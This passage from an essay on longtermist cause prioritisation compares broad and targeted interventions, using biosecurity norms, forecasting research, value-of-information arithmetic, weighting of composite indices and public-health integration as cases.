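The taboo and the mirror-bacteria norm are at opposite ends of the range of conduct covered, and their profiles differ in other ways too.

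| | Taboo on biological weapons | Norm against creating mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway specificity | Many paths, through governments, armed forces and scientists; loosely tied to any one result | Several paths, through scientists, funders and regulators; closely tied to one result |
| Scenario dependence | Moderate; useful wherever a state or group might want such weapons | High; useful only if somebody would otherwise make a dangerous mirror bacterium |
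| Timing | Already at work; new treaty measures take years to negotiate | Changed some scientists' aims within a year or two; the danger was at least a decade away in 2024 |
| Leverage | Unknown; nearly every state has joined, so further gains probably depend on better compliance | Unknown; cheap to establish, but nobody has observed the danger |

The mirror norm has more than one causal path, so it isn't narrow in every sense. If one funder ignores it, a regulator may still block the project. But all the paths serve to prevent one kind of organism, so the norm is about as specific in what it prevents as asteroid defence.

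The norm against making mirror bacteria matters only if several conditions all hold. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.5 chance that mirror bacteria become feasible this century, a 0.5 chance that they would then be as dangerous as the signatories fear, and a 0.4 chance that, if so, somebody would make one without a norm. The norm then matters in only 10 per cent of possible futures (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4), and halving any of these probabilities halves its expected value. A similar mistake would affect the value of the taboo on biological weapons less, because the taboo covers many diseases and many possible users, though it would lose much of its value if states stopped wanting such weapons for other reasons.

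The two norms also overlap. A state that built a mirror bacterium as a weapon would already be breaking the Convention, so the newer norm adds protection mainly against well-meaning researchers, who are also the people most likely to comply. The taboo on weapons has survived at least one enormous violation, but researchers would have to comply with the newer norm every time, because a mirror bacterium that escaped and spread might be impossible to eradicate.

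Mirror bacteria may be closer than the timing entry suggests. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts. The norm allows much of this work because the parts may be useful in medicine. A rule against only the finished organism permits most legitimate research, but it also permits work that makes the organism easier to build.

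Biosecurity thus includes both fairly broad and highly targeted interventions, and a funder can't tell from the name of the cause area which kind she is supporting. The taboo on biological weapons is closer in pathway specificity to AI safety field-building than to the norm against creating mirror bacteria. A foundation might still put both norms in a single budget for "targeted" work. If biologists then found that mirror bacteria could not survive outside a laboratory, the mirror norm would lose nearly all its value, while the weapons taboo would keep almost all of its value.

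## Forecasting research

Forecasting research could help funders make good bets about future events. For example, a funder who pays for a norm against mirror bacteria is betting that somebody might otherwise make them, and on roughly when. The term covers three activities: psychologists study how to forecast accurately; companies and non-profits run markets, platforms and panels that produce forecasts on many subjects; and individual forecasters estimate the answer to a single question, such as when advanced AI will arrive.

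The best-known research on forecasting methods is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He and his colleagues ran tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. They scored the answers and called the most accurate people superforecasters. Tetlock also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which mostly collects forecasts from experts and superforecasters. Other forecasting institutions include Metaculus, a platform where members compete for points, and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

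Wiblin's *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?* lists prediction markets among the broader interventions. In his 2017 interview with Wiblin, Beckstead asked how people might make better choices at critical junctures. He thought it plausibly good to test Tetlock's methods, popularise them and build them into society, though he was less sure about this kind of work than about preventing catastrophes. People could use these methods at junctures that nobody has yet identified.

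### Accuracy and distance

Tetlock's early tournaments still provide the standard result on how far ahead people can forecast. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That advantage of about eight months is useful to a diplomat, but it gives little reason to trust anyone's forecast for 2100.

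A later tournament covered longer periods. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Thirty-eight of the near-term questions had answers by mid-2025, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. The long-term questions remain open. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy to be examined when more answers arrive in 2030. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he knows of only one study of forecasts made 25 years ahead.

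The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2050. Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

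One of the panel's short-term forecasts soon looked too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected over eight months.

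Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Alexander describes two possible explanations. Forecasters usually do best by starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly, but this strategy may work badly in a field that is changing so fast. Or the misses may amount to one piece of bad luck, since AI capabilities tend to advance together. If the first explanation is right, a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, the subject on which many longtermists most want forecasts.

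### People and machines

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, built by the company Cassi AI. This means the data could not show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so FRI had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares steadily improving machines with a fixed record of human performance.

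*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price along with the question. A program that copied this price would have done very well. By August, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after Dominus adjusted for the number of comparisons.

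Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and bots forecast the same new questions. For *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions in early 2026. Metaculus picked the bots by their scores on other questions and hid the professionals' answers from them. If a yes/no question resolves as "yes", the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

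A score of zero is a tie, and −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95 per cent interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports an average of −0.26 in the latest round, which is statistically no different from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

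When forecasting a few months ahead, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

In a test by FRI about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic would be if governments required DNA screening, than at ordinary ones. Even a correct answer can mislead a minister choosing a policy, who needs to know what the policy would cause. If governments tend to require screening after a scare, for example, screening will be associated with higher risk without causing it.

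### From a forecast to a decision

*Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* argues that forecasts matter to the extent that they directly affect important decisions. By this measure, an accurate forecast achieves nothing if everyone acts as they would have without it. Lennart Heim recalls in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he belonged to a group of forecasters who correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That is evidence of skill, but showing that the prediction had an effect would also require finding someone who prepared differently because of it.

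Such evidence is scarce, partly because clients want secrecy. FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that its work has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards required as models become more capable. He adds that FRI has advised senior American security officials, but that he can't publish the details.

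Rosenberg's clearest public example involves the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and they disagreed about AI's effects for reasons that had little to do with progress on those tests. Rosenberg says these results partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, and its public announcement cites the tournament. This is reasonable evidence that forecasting research influenced a funding decision, but we don't know whether the funder would have done the same anyway or whether the new tests have made anyone safer.

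Influence can also be harmful. One commenter suggested that FRI's advice had plausibly made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, which the commenter considered absurdly low. Rosenberg replied that the advice mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree. That agreement does not guarantee that their forecasts are accurate.

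Many forecasts are also hard to act on. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that decision-makers can do little with the probability of one outcome unless they also know why it is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to provide some of this information in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In that study, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change with various AI capabilities and safeguards.

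### The dispute over funding

Tereick (2024) announced that Open Philanthropy had made forecasting an official area for grants, with two full-time staff by January 2024. One critic of such funding is a forecaster who ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that effective altruists have given nearly $100 million to forecasting, and finds no decision that is demonstrably better as a result, whereas donors to animal welfare can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. The critic thinks that enthusiasts started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on, and that forecasting feels productive mainly because it is an enjoyable game. The critic also argues that funders who support unlikely projects in the hope of a few big successes should stop when none appear.

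Rosenberg shares some of these concerns and says he is unsure whether forecasting research will have enough impact. But he thinks it should be compared with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure. Governments and donors spend billions on AI policy, so he considers it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust. The critic answers that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it.

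Another commenter argued that Rosenberg's defence rests mostly on arguments about AI, so forecasting should have to compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison and said that most of FRI's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* said that forecasting has a poor record so far but may become more useful as advanced AI approaches and the important questions become easier to state precisely.

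A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, proposed finding the parts of an organisation that use forecasts, adding up the money they control, and estimating how much the forecasts change the way it is spent. She expects most organisations that show an interest in forecasting to do nothing substantive, and knew of no randomised trial, though she was working on one. Until someone produces such figures, the critic is right that the public case is weak. Because some cases are confidential, the lack of public successes is weaker evidence against forecasting, but a donor who hasn't seen those cases can't count them in its favour.

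### What one forecast is worth

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on one of two AI safety training programmes. The fast one is worth 100 units if advanced AI arrives within five years and 10 if it arrives later. The slow one is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years and 60 if it arrives later. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it arrives within five years.

Fast programme: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37

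Slow programme: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 60 = 42

Without further information, she chooses the slow programme. Now suppose she can first ask a group of forecasters, who will answer "soon" or "later" and have a 0.8 chance of being right whichever is true. They will answer "soon" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Her probability of early arrival then rises to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, and she switches to the fast programme. If they answer "later", it falls to 0.10 and she stays with the slow one. Her expected value is

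0.24 × 100 + 0.14 × 10 + 0.56 × 60 + 0.06 × 0 = 59

The value of information is the improvement over deciding without the forecast, or 59 − 42 = 17 units. At the slow programme's rate of 42 units for $10 million, those 17 units are worth about $4 million.

| Prior chance of early arrival | Forecasters' accuracy | Value of the forecast (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 |
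| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 |

The forecast in the last row is good but has no value. The fast programme is better only if the chance of early arrival is above one in three. A funder who starts at 0.05 would raise her estimate only to 0.17 after a forecast of "soon", so she would choose the slow programme whatever the forecasters said.

The forecast's value also depends on whether the funder would act on it. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that she would, it is worth 1.7 units instead of 17. If she trusts the forecasters too much, believing their accuracy is 0.8 when they are really guessing, following them gives her an expected value of 39.5, which is 2.5 less than ignoring them would. This error is easy to make because nobody has established how accurate forecasters are about AI five years ahead. It could cost her the equivalent of about $600,000, far more than the forecasters'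 fee.

### One method, many users

Unlike the funder's forecast, which serves one purpose, a better forecasting method can serve anyone. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* shows that the customers are already varied. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers. The startup Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry. Other customers want help choosing which medical treatments to fund. A co-founder of Preseen worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

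Suppose each user has a 0.99 chance of being harmless, in which case a better decision is worth 1 unit, and a 0.01 chance of wanting to do serious damage, in which case it costs the world 50. With one user, the expected benefit is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 units, and the chance of helping a dangerous person is 1 per cent. With 100 independent users, the expected benefit is 49 units, but the chance of helping at least one dangerous person is

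1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the damage were 150 units instead of 50, 100 new users would do an expected 51 units of net harm. Wiblin warned about this case, in which each new user makes things worse on average.

Adding up the benefits to each user can also overstate the total benefit. Much of what a trader gains from a better forecast comes from other traders' losses. Better forecasts might help two hostile governments avoid a war that neither wants, or they might help one of them pick a better moment to attack.

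In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched a public dashboard of risk estimates from four leading AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' median probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent from FRI's expert panel. The four models' estimates ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. At most one of these figures can be the right basis for a budget. If governments consult different forecasters, some will probably prepare too much and others too little, whereas if they all consult the same one, they will all err in the same direction.

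### The profiles of a method and a forecast

The table compares research on forecasting methods with the forecast that the funder commissioned.

| | Forecasting as a method | One forecast for one funder |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway specificity | Very many paths, through any decision that depends on uncertain events; loosely tied to any one result | One main path, through her choice of programme; closely tied to that choice |
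| Scenario dependence | Fairly low; useful wherever events are partly predictable and decision-makers listen | High; all the benefit comes from early arrival |
| Timing | Years to develop and spread, though an AI system can now apply it in minutes | Useful only if it comes before she commits the money |
| Leverage | Unknown, and possibly negative | About $4 million of value in the example; zero if it can't change her choice |

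The scenario entry for the single forecast comes from the earlier figures. If AI arrives early, the forecast adds 24 units to the funder's expected value, because she might otherwise have funded nothing useful. If AI arrives late, it subtracts 7, because she sometimes switches programmes for no good reason.

How much forecasting research can achieve depends partly on how much more accurate forecasts can become. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3 to 6 per cent less error than simple statistical models on film revenues and sports. Further research would add little if most events are as unpredictable as football matches, but Alexander thinks it more likely that machines will forecast far better than the best people.

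A forecast on a single question can also have broad effects, because people may use it for more than its original purpose. Rosenberg notes that predicted dates for advanced AI affect career advice, popular videos and Anthropic's plans. If the funder published her forecast, students, companies and governments might all act on it, and it would have many more paths than the table shows.

Forecasting is broad as a method but targeted in a given use, even when the same people apply the same skill. A grant for "forecasting" could pay for work on the method or for a particular use, and the label may not make clear which. Most of FRI's money has gone to AI or automation, so its work on AI is considerably more targeted than the method it studies.

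## Whether there are two kinds, one scale or several dimensions

Forecasting research has a broad method and targeted uses. It could be a borderline case between two kinds of intervention, a project near the middle of one scale, or evidence that "broad" and "targeted" each cover several properties. These three interpretations have different implications for longtermist projects in general, so it should be possible to test them.

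If broad and targeted interventions are two kinds, either projects should fall into two clusters with few in between, or a sharp criterion should divide them. The criterion also has to be informative. A funder could divide projects by whether their names begin with a letter before N, but she would learn nothing else about a project from knowing its group.

If there is one scale, the different properties that the word "broad" covers should usually go together. For example, a project with more causal paths than another should usually be useful in more scenarios too. If there are several dimensions, it should be easy to find projects that are broad in one respect and targeted in another, and they should not be rare.

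### Looking for clusters

Psychologists face a similar question about whether people with a diagnosis form a separate group or are at the far end of traits that everybody has. They use taxometric tests to look for a hidden boundary in the data. In one such test, they rank people by one symptom, cut the list at successive points, and compare the average of a second symptom above and below each cut. If there is a boundary, the difference should be largest near it.

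*Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that used these tests. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and language impairment mostly looked continuous, while autism mostly looked like a separate category. But all four studies that found autism as a whole to be a category had combined, or probably combined, separately recruited groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers, for at least part of their samples. In simulations, combining groups this way consistently produced false categories from continuous data.

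The usual examples of broad and targeted work, education and asteroid defence, are weak evidence for two kinds because writers choose them for being so different. Suppose projects were spread evenly from 0 to 10 in breadth, and a writer took her examples only from below 2 and above 8. Her examples would form two clusters even though the projects did not. A list of awkward cases, such as AI safety field-building and forecasting research, has the opposite bias, because whoever draws it up is looking for cases in the middle.

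A fairer sample would include every grant that several funders made in a given year, but nobody seems to have tested one. Running standard clustering software on the grants wouldn't be enough, because clustering methods impose groups on the data instead of testing whether there are any, as Toffalini and colleagues point out.

### The argument from foreseeability

The best argument for two kinds comes from Beckstead's definition, which seems to depend on whether the people doing the work can name the effect they are aiming at. An engineer working on asteroid deflection can complete the sentence "We are doing this so that, in the far future, ..." with "no asteroid will have wiped us out", but a mathematics teacher has no such answer. Whether someone can name an effect looks like a yes-or-no matter, so this argument doesn't depend on interventions forming clusters.

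The criterion is also informative because someone who can name the effect can list what might prevent it, check whether the work is making it more likely, and stop if it becomes impossible. Someone who relies on unforeseeable ripple effects can't do any of this and has to judge the work by its nearer results.

One difficulty is that people can foresee effects to different degrees. Beckstead says that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. By contrast, it was clear that the framing of the United States Constitution might shape the long-run future, but hard to say in advance which measures to take. The asteroid engineer knows both that her work could matter and what it should do. The framers are somewhere between her and the teacher.

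The answers can also vary in detail. A person might hope for a better world, for fewer wars, for no nuclear war, or for no missile launch caused by a false alarm. The teacher could honestly give the first answer. If that answer counts as naming an effect, nearly every project is targeted, but if only the last one counts, very few are. Beckstead doesn't specify how much detail is enough, because his definition uses comparative terms: "more specific effects" and a "relatively narrow class".

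Even the engineer's foresight is limited. Beckstead finds existential risk reduction attractive partly because it works even if people know very little about what the far future will be like. The engineer can name humanity's survival as her aim, but most of the value of survival comes from what later generations do with it, and she can foresee that no better than the teacher can.

Another difficulty is that a project can have both aims. A funder might expect 70 per cent of the value of an AI safety fellowship to come from reducing risk from AI, and 30 per cent from whatever else the fellows go on to do. A second funder might put the shares at 40 and 60 per cent. The shares can take any value, so there is no obvious point at which the fellowship changes from targeted to broad.

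A defender of two kinds can reply that kinds can be distinct even when the boundary between them is vague. Day and night are different even though nobody can say in which minute dusk becomes night. Mixed projects are no more of a problem, since copper and zinc are still two metals even though brass can contain them in varying proportions. The reply is correct to this extent: borderline and mixed cases alone can't prove that there is only one scale.

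But "day" and "night" are useful words largely because dusk is short. If dusk lasted for most of every 24 hours, people would do better to give the time. "Broad" and "targeted" would likewise be less useful if most longtermist projects fell somewhere between them. Whether they do is the question about clusters again, and nobody has the data to answer it.

The reply's two kinds are also less useful to a funder than she might want. Even if she accepts that projects with a nameable aim are one kind, that kind includes both refuges and asteroid deflection, and refuges depend less on a single scenario. Foreseeability depends on what planners know, so it affects how much of a project's profile they can fill in, but they can't infer the entries from it.

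### Cotton-Barratt's correlations

In his comment on Wiblin's post, Cotton-Barratt suggested three correlations that bear on whether there is one scale:

1. Indirect interventions have more opportunities to be broad than direct ones.
2. Indirect interventions are typically more speculative than direct ones.
3. Broad interventions are often more robust, by which he means less speculative, than narrow ones.

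As before, "indirect" means many causal steps and "broad" many causal paths.

The first claim is easy to accept, because paths can branch at every extra step. If each intermediate stage of a plan can happen in two ways, a plan with one such stage has 2 paths and a plan with five has 32. But this shows only that an indirect plan could have many paths, and the nanotechnology researcher's plan has many steps but a single path.

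The second and third claims fit common sense and the earlier arithmetic of steps and paths. But all three are judgements by one experienced person, who qualified them with words such as "typically" and "often" and offered no measurements.

Together, the three claims count against a single scale. If the more indirect of two projects is also broader and more speculative, the pair fits the first two claims but contradicts the third, because the broader project is also the more speculative one. No pair of projects that differ in all three respects can fit all three claims. If the claims hold equally often, each therefore holds for at most two-thirds of such pairs, compared with the half expected by chance.

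Cotton-Barratt may have meant the third claim only as a comparison between projects with about the same number of steps, in which case it could nearly always be true. That reading makes his claims easier to reconcile, but it doesn't support a single scale either, because it treats the number of steps and the number of paths as separate influences on how speculative a project is.

To test the claims, researchers could take 200 grants from the fairer sample described above. They would first fix the goal, for example reducing existential risk this century, and agree on how much detail the causal diagrams should include. A different team would then rate each of four properties: the number of steps, the number of paths, how speculative the work is, and its scenario dependence. The teams should not see one another's ratings, because someone who has just called a project "broad" may rate it as broad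 in every other respect. At least two people should rate each property, to check whether they agree.

Kendall's tau would be a suitable measure of how closely the order of projects on one property matches their order on another. It is the share of pairs of projects that are in the same order on both properties, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 if the order is always the same and −1 if it is always reversed. Two hundred grants give 19,900 pairs.

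Suppose the researchers express three properties so that a higher rating always means broader, and there are no ties. The share of pairs on which all three agree is then

(1 + τ₁₂ + τ₁₃ + τ₂₃) / 4

where τ₁₂ is the tau between the first and second properties, and so on. If every tau is 0.9, the properties agree on about 93 per cent of pairs, and a funder would lose little by using one scale. If every tau is 0.6, they agree on 70 per cent. If the properties are unrelated, they still agree on a quarter of pairs by luck. Careless ratings would push tau towards zero, so a low figure would be good evidence against one scale only if the raters of each property had largely agreed with one another.

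### Comparing the profiles

The table puts the hard cases side by side, with refuges added. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Pathway specificity | Scenario dependence | Timing | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety field-building | Many paths; loose tie to any one result | High | Two to eight years | Unknown |
| Taboo on biological weapons | Many paths; loose tie | Moderate | Already at work | Unknown |
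| Norm against mirror bacteria | Several paths; close tie | High | A year or two | Unknown |
| Forecasting as a method | Very many paths; loose tie | Fairly low | Years | Unknown, possibly negative |
| One forecast for one funder | One main path; close tie | High | Before she commits the money | About $4 million in the invented example |
| Refuges | One main path; close tie | Moderate; useful in several catastrophes | From the day they open | Unknown |

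Comparing refuges with field-building gives the clearest case for several dimensions. Field-building works through many more paths, but refuges are useful in more scenarios. Which is broader depends on whether breadth means the number of paths or the number of scenarios.

However, few pairs in the table conflict like this if we compare only the number of paths and scenario dependence. The six cases make fifteen pairs, and in thirteen of them one project is at least as broad as the other on both properties. The two exceptions are refuges compared with field-building and refuges compared with the mirror norm. This is some evidence that the two properties tend to go together, but it is weak because there are only six cases, all hand-picked, and because ratings as coarse as "high" and "moderate" produce ties that can hide conflicts.

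Timing adds more conflicts between the dimensions. If a longer lag counts as broader, field-building is broader than the weapons taboo in timing but not in scenario dependence. If a shorter lag counts as broader, forecasting as a method is no longer the broadest case on every dimension. Neither convention is obviously right, since Todd found that people often confuse broad longtermism with patient longtermism. The leverage column helps little because most of its entries are unknown.

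The properties clearly conflict in some cases, so they are distinct, and to that extent the case for several dimensions holds. But these conflicts don't show how often a funder would go wrong by treating the properties as one.

### One score hides a choice of weights

A funder who likes profiles may still want to reduce each one to a single number. Suppose she rates two new projects, A and B, from 0 (as targeted as possible) to 1 (as broad as possible), and counts a longer lag as broader.

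| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of path | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Breadth across scenarios | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Timing | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average if path counts double | 0.55 | 0.48 |

B is broader when all three properties have equal weight, but doubling the weight of path makes A broader, even though the projects are the same. If the other two properties have equal weight, A overtakes B once path has more than about 38 per cent of the total, compared with 33 per cent when all three are equal.

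Economists have studied this problem because many published rankings of countries and universities are weighted averages. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, measure how fragile such a ranking is. They blend the original weights with any other set of weights and ask how large the other set's share can be before the ranking might reverse. For B's lead over A, the answer is

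0.033 / (0.033 + 0.4) ≈ 0.08

B leads by 0.033 with equal weights, and A leads by at most 0.4, when only path counts. Someone would need to be more than 92 per cent committed to equal weights to be sure that B is broader.

Agreeing on a range of weights may not help much. Seth and McGillivray test rankings assuming people have agreed on the lowest and highest weight for each component. Suppose everyone agrees that each of the three weights should be between 0.3 and 0.4. B is still ahead with equal weights, but if path gets 0.4 and the others get 0.3 each, A leads by 0.52 to 0.51.

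The ranking also depends on the scale chosen for the ratings. Breadth across scenarios has no natural unit, so the funder could replace each breadth rating with its square root, which keeps projects in the same order on that property. A's 0.2 becomes 0.45 and B's 0.8 becomes 0.89. With equal weights, A is now ahead by 0.58 to 0.56.

Some comparisons avoid both problems. Foster and colleagues prove that one option ranks at least as high as another under every possible set of weights exactly when it scores at least as high on every component. If a project C scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, it would be broader than both A and B whatever the weights. The result also holds under any rescaling that keeps the order of the options on each component. Rankings such as "high", "moderate" and "low" are therefore enough, which helps because hardly anyone could justify a figure such as 0.7.

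If breadth covers only paths and scenarios, the weapons taboo is broader in this way than the norm against mirror bacteria. Forecasting as a method is likewise broader than a single forecast. Refuges and field-building can't be compared this way, so a funder who ranks them is judging which property matters more.

Foster and colleagues also tried their method on the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards. They found that a significant proportion of comparisons between countries held under any weights, but that many comparisons among the top ten countries were fragile. Weights would probably also matter more for pairs of longtermist projects that are hard to separate than for pairs that are obviously different. *Composite Indices*, by the same economists, links the number of comparisons that survive a change of weights to Kendall's tau. A survey of grants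 could therefore also show a funder how often her choice of weights would matter.

### Vertical and horizontal health programmes

Public health has had a similar dispute for much longer. People argued for decades over whether vertical or horizontal programmes were better. A vertical programme is a free-standing effort against one disease, with its own goals, timetable and budget. A horizontal programme works through the ordinary health system.

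Atun, de Jongh and colleagues, in *Integration of targeted health interventions into health systems*, call this a "false dichotomy". Their framework divides a health system into functions, including governance, financing, planning, service delivery, monitoring, and efforts to encourage people to use a service. For each function, an analyst judges whether a programme is fully, partly or not at all integrated. The framework is neutral on whether full integration is desirable.

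A companion review, *A systematic review of the evidence on integration of targeted health interventions* (Atun et al., 2010), covered 55 evaluations. According to *Integrating the Prevention and Control of Rheumatic Heart Disease* (Abrams, Watkins and colleagues, 2020), Atun et al. showed that programmes varied in how integrated they were and stressed the lack of evidence that more integrated programmes were always more effective.

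Abrams and colleagues then applied the framework to five programmes against rheumatic heart disease. None was wholly integrated or wholly separate. They scored each programme from 1 to 3 on each of the six functions, and every programme's total was 9 or 10 out of a possible 18.

These totals make the five programmes look half-integrated and much alike. The separate scores were more informative because they showed that financing was usually partly or fully integrated, while planning and monitoring almost never were. A health minister who saw only the total wouldn't know that the money already went through the ordinary system but decisions about how to use it were made outside that system.

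Some programmes are deliberately both broad and targeted. The review *The impact of programs for prevention of mother-to-child transmission of HIV* describes a "diagonal" approach, which uses a programme against one disease to strengthen the general health system, for example by paying for laboratories that other services also need. *Replenishing Hope* (Watt, Yousef and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ethiopia built up a body of community health workers to fight malaria and soon had them treating several diseases.

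Giving up the dichotomy hasn't ended the dispute. Watt and colleagues say that integration still has no single definition and that people can waste time arguing over the word. They still argue for more integration, though they accept that it doesn't always improve results.

There is some evidence on more specific questions. Atun, de Jongh and colleagues (2011), in *Integration of priority population, health and nutrition interventions into health systems*, found only 12 suitable studies and could not draw a general conclusion about whether integrated delivery was better. One of these, a trial in Sacramento, compared addiction treatment that included primary medical care with treatment that left such care to separate clinics. Among patients with a medical condition linked to their addiction, 69 per cent of those in the combined programme were abstinent, compared with 55 per cent of the others.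 There was no significant difference among patients without such a condition.

The comparison with longtermism has limits. An analyst can read a heart programme's accounts to find out who pays for it, but can't look up how much of a norm's value depends on one scenario. Health researchers have also measured results within a few years. Their experience supports describing projects by their separate properties, but doesn't show that longtermists can rate those properties reliably.

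### Which property each argument relies on

The familiar arguments for broad or targeted work each rely on one or two properties, and they apply only to projects that have them.

| Argument | Favours | What it relies on | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1500 or 1800 could not have picked the right problem | Broad | Timing, and how little people know about distant problems | Dangers that are near and already known |
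| The main dangers now come from technologies that people can name | Targeted | Timing, and how much people know about near dangers | Dangers that nobody has thought of |
| A plan with one long chain fails if any step fails | Broad | Pathway specificity: the number of steps and paths | Many paths that share a step |
| General capacities are useful whatever happens | Broad | Scenario dependence | Capacities that do great harm in some futures |
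| It is easier to find out whether the work succeeds | Targeted | Few steps and a short lag | Precise projects with distant effects |
| The work has very large effects if it succeeds | Targeted | Leverage within one scenario | Scenarios that are very unlikely |
| Broad work already receives far more money | Targeted | Leverage | Fields where broad work is the poorer side |

People make a mistake when they use an argument for one kind of breadth to defend another. Suppose somebody calls AI safety field-building "broad" because the people it trains can help in many ways, and then defends it with the argument from 1500, which is about distant problems that nobody can identify. Field-building addresses a danger that its supporters have already named and that many of them expect within years. Being able to help in many ways is an advantage, but a different one from not having to identify the problem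 in advance.

Readers can make a similar mistake with the word "robust". In *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, Wiblin says he is most excited about ways to reduce future risks that work in a wide range of scenarios, which he calls "capacity building". Refuges work in a wider range of scenarios than field-building, despite having fewer paths. Someone persuaded by Wiblin's reason should therefore judge a project by the scenario column, regardless of its usual label.

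Neglect can even be a reason to favour broad work. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports that only around 7 per cent of international health aid goes to broad work on health systems, while most goes to programmes against specific diseases. Health systems may not be neglected overall, because governments also pay for their own hospitals and clinics. But the aid figures show that a donor can't tell how crowded a field is from how broad its work is.

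Beckstead's case for reducing existential risk combines several of these considerations. He says that such work needs little knowledge of the far future, that the threats are genuine, and that markets, governments and philanthropists have no great incentive to address them. The point about knowledge concerns foreseeability, and the point about incentives concerns leverage. A critic could accept one and reject the other, and that position would be hard to express if the only question were whether targeted work is better.

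### When the two words are good enough

The labels "broad" and "targeted" can still be useful. Toffalini and colleagues note that a diagnosis can help decide who gets services even if the trait behind it is continuous. Similarly, a foundation may need two budgets and two teams, and a rough division does little harm if staff can move projects from one to the other.

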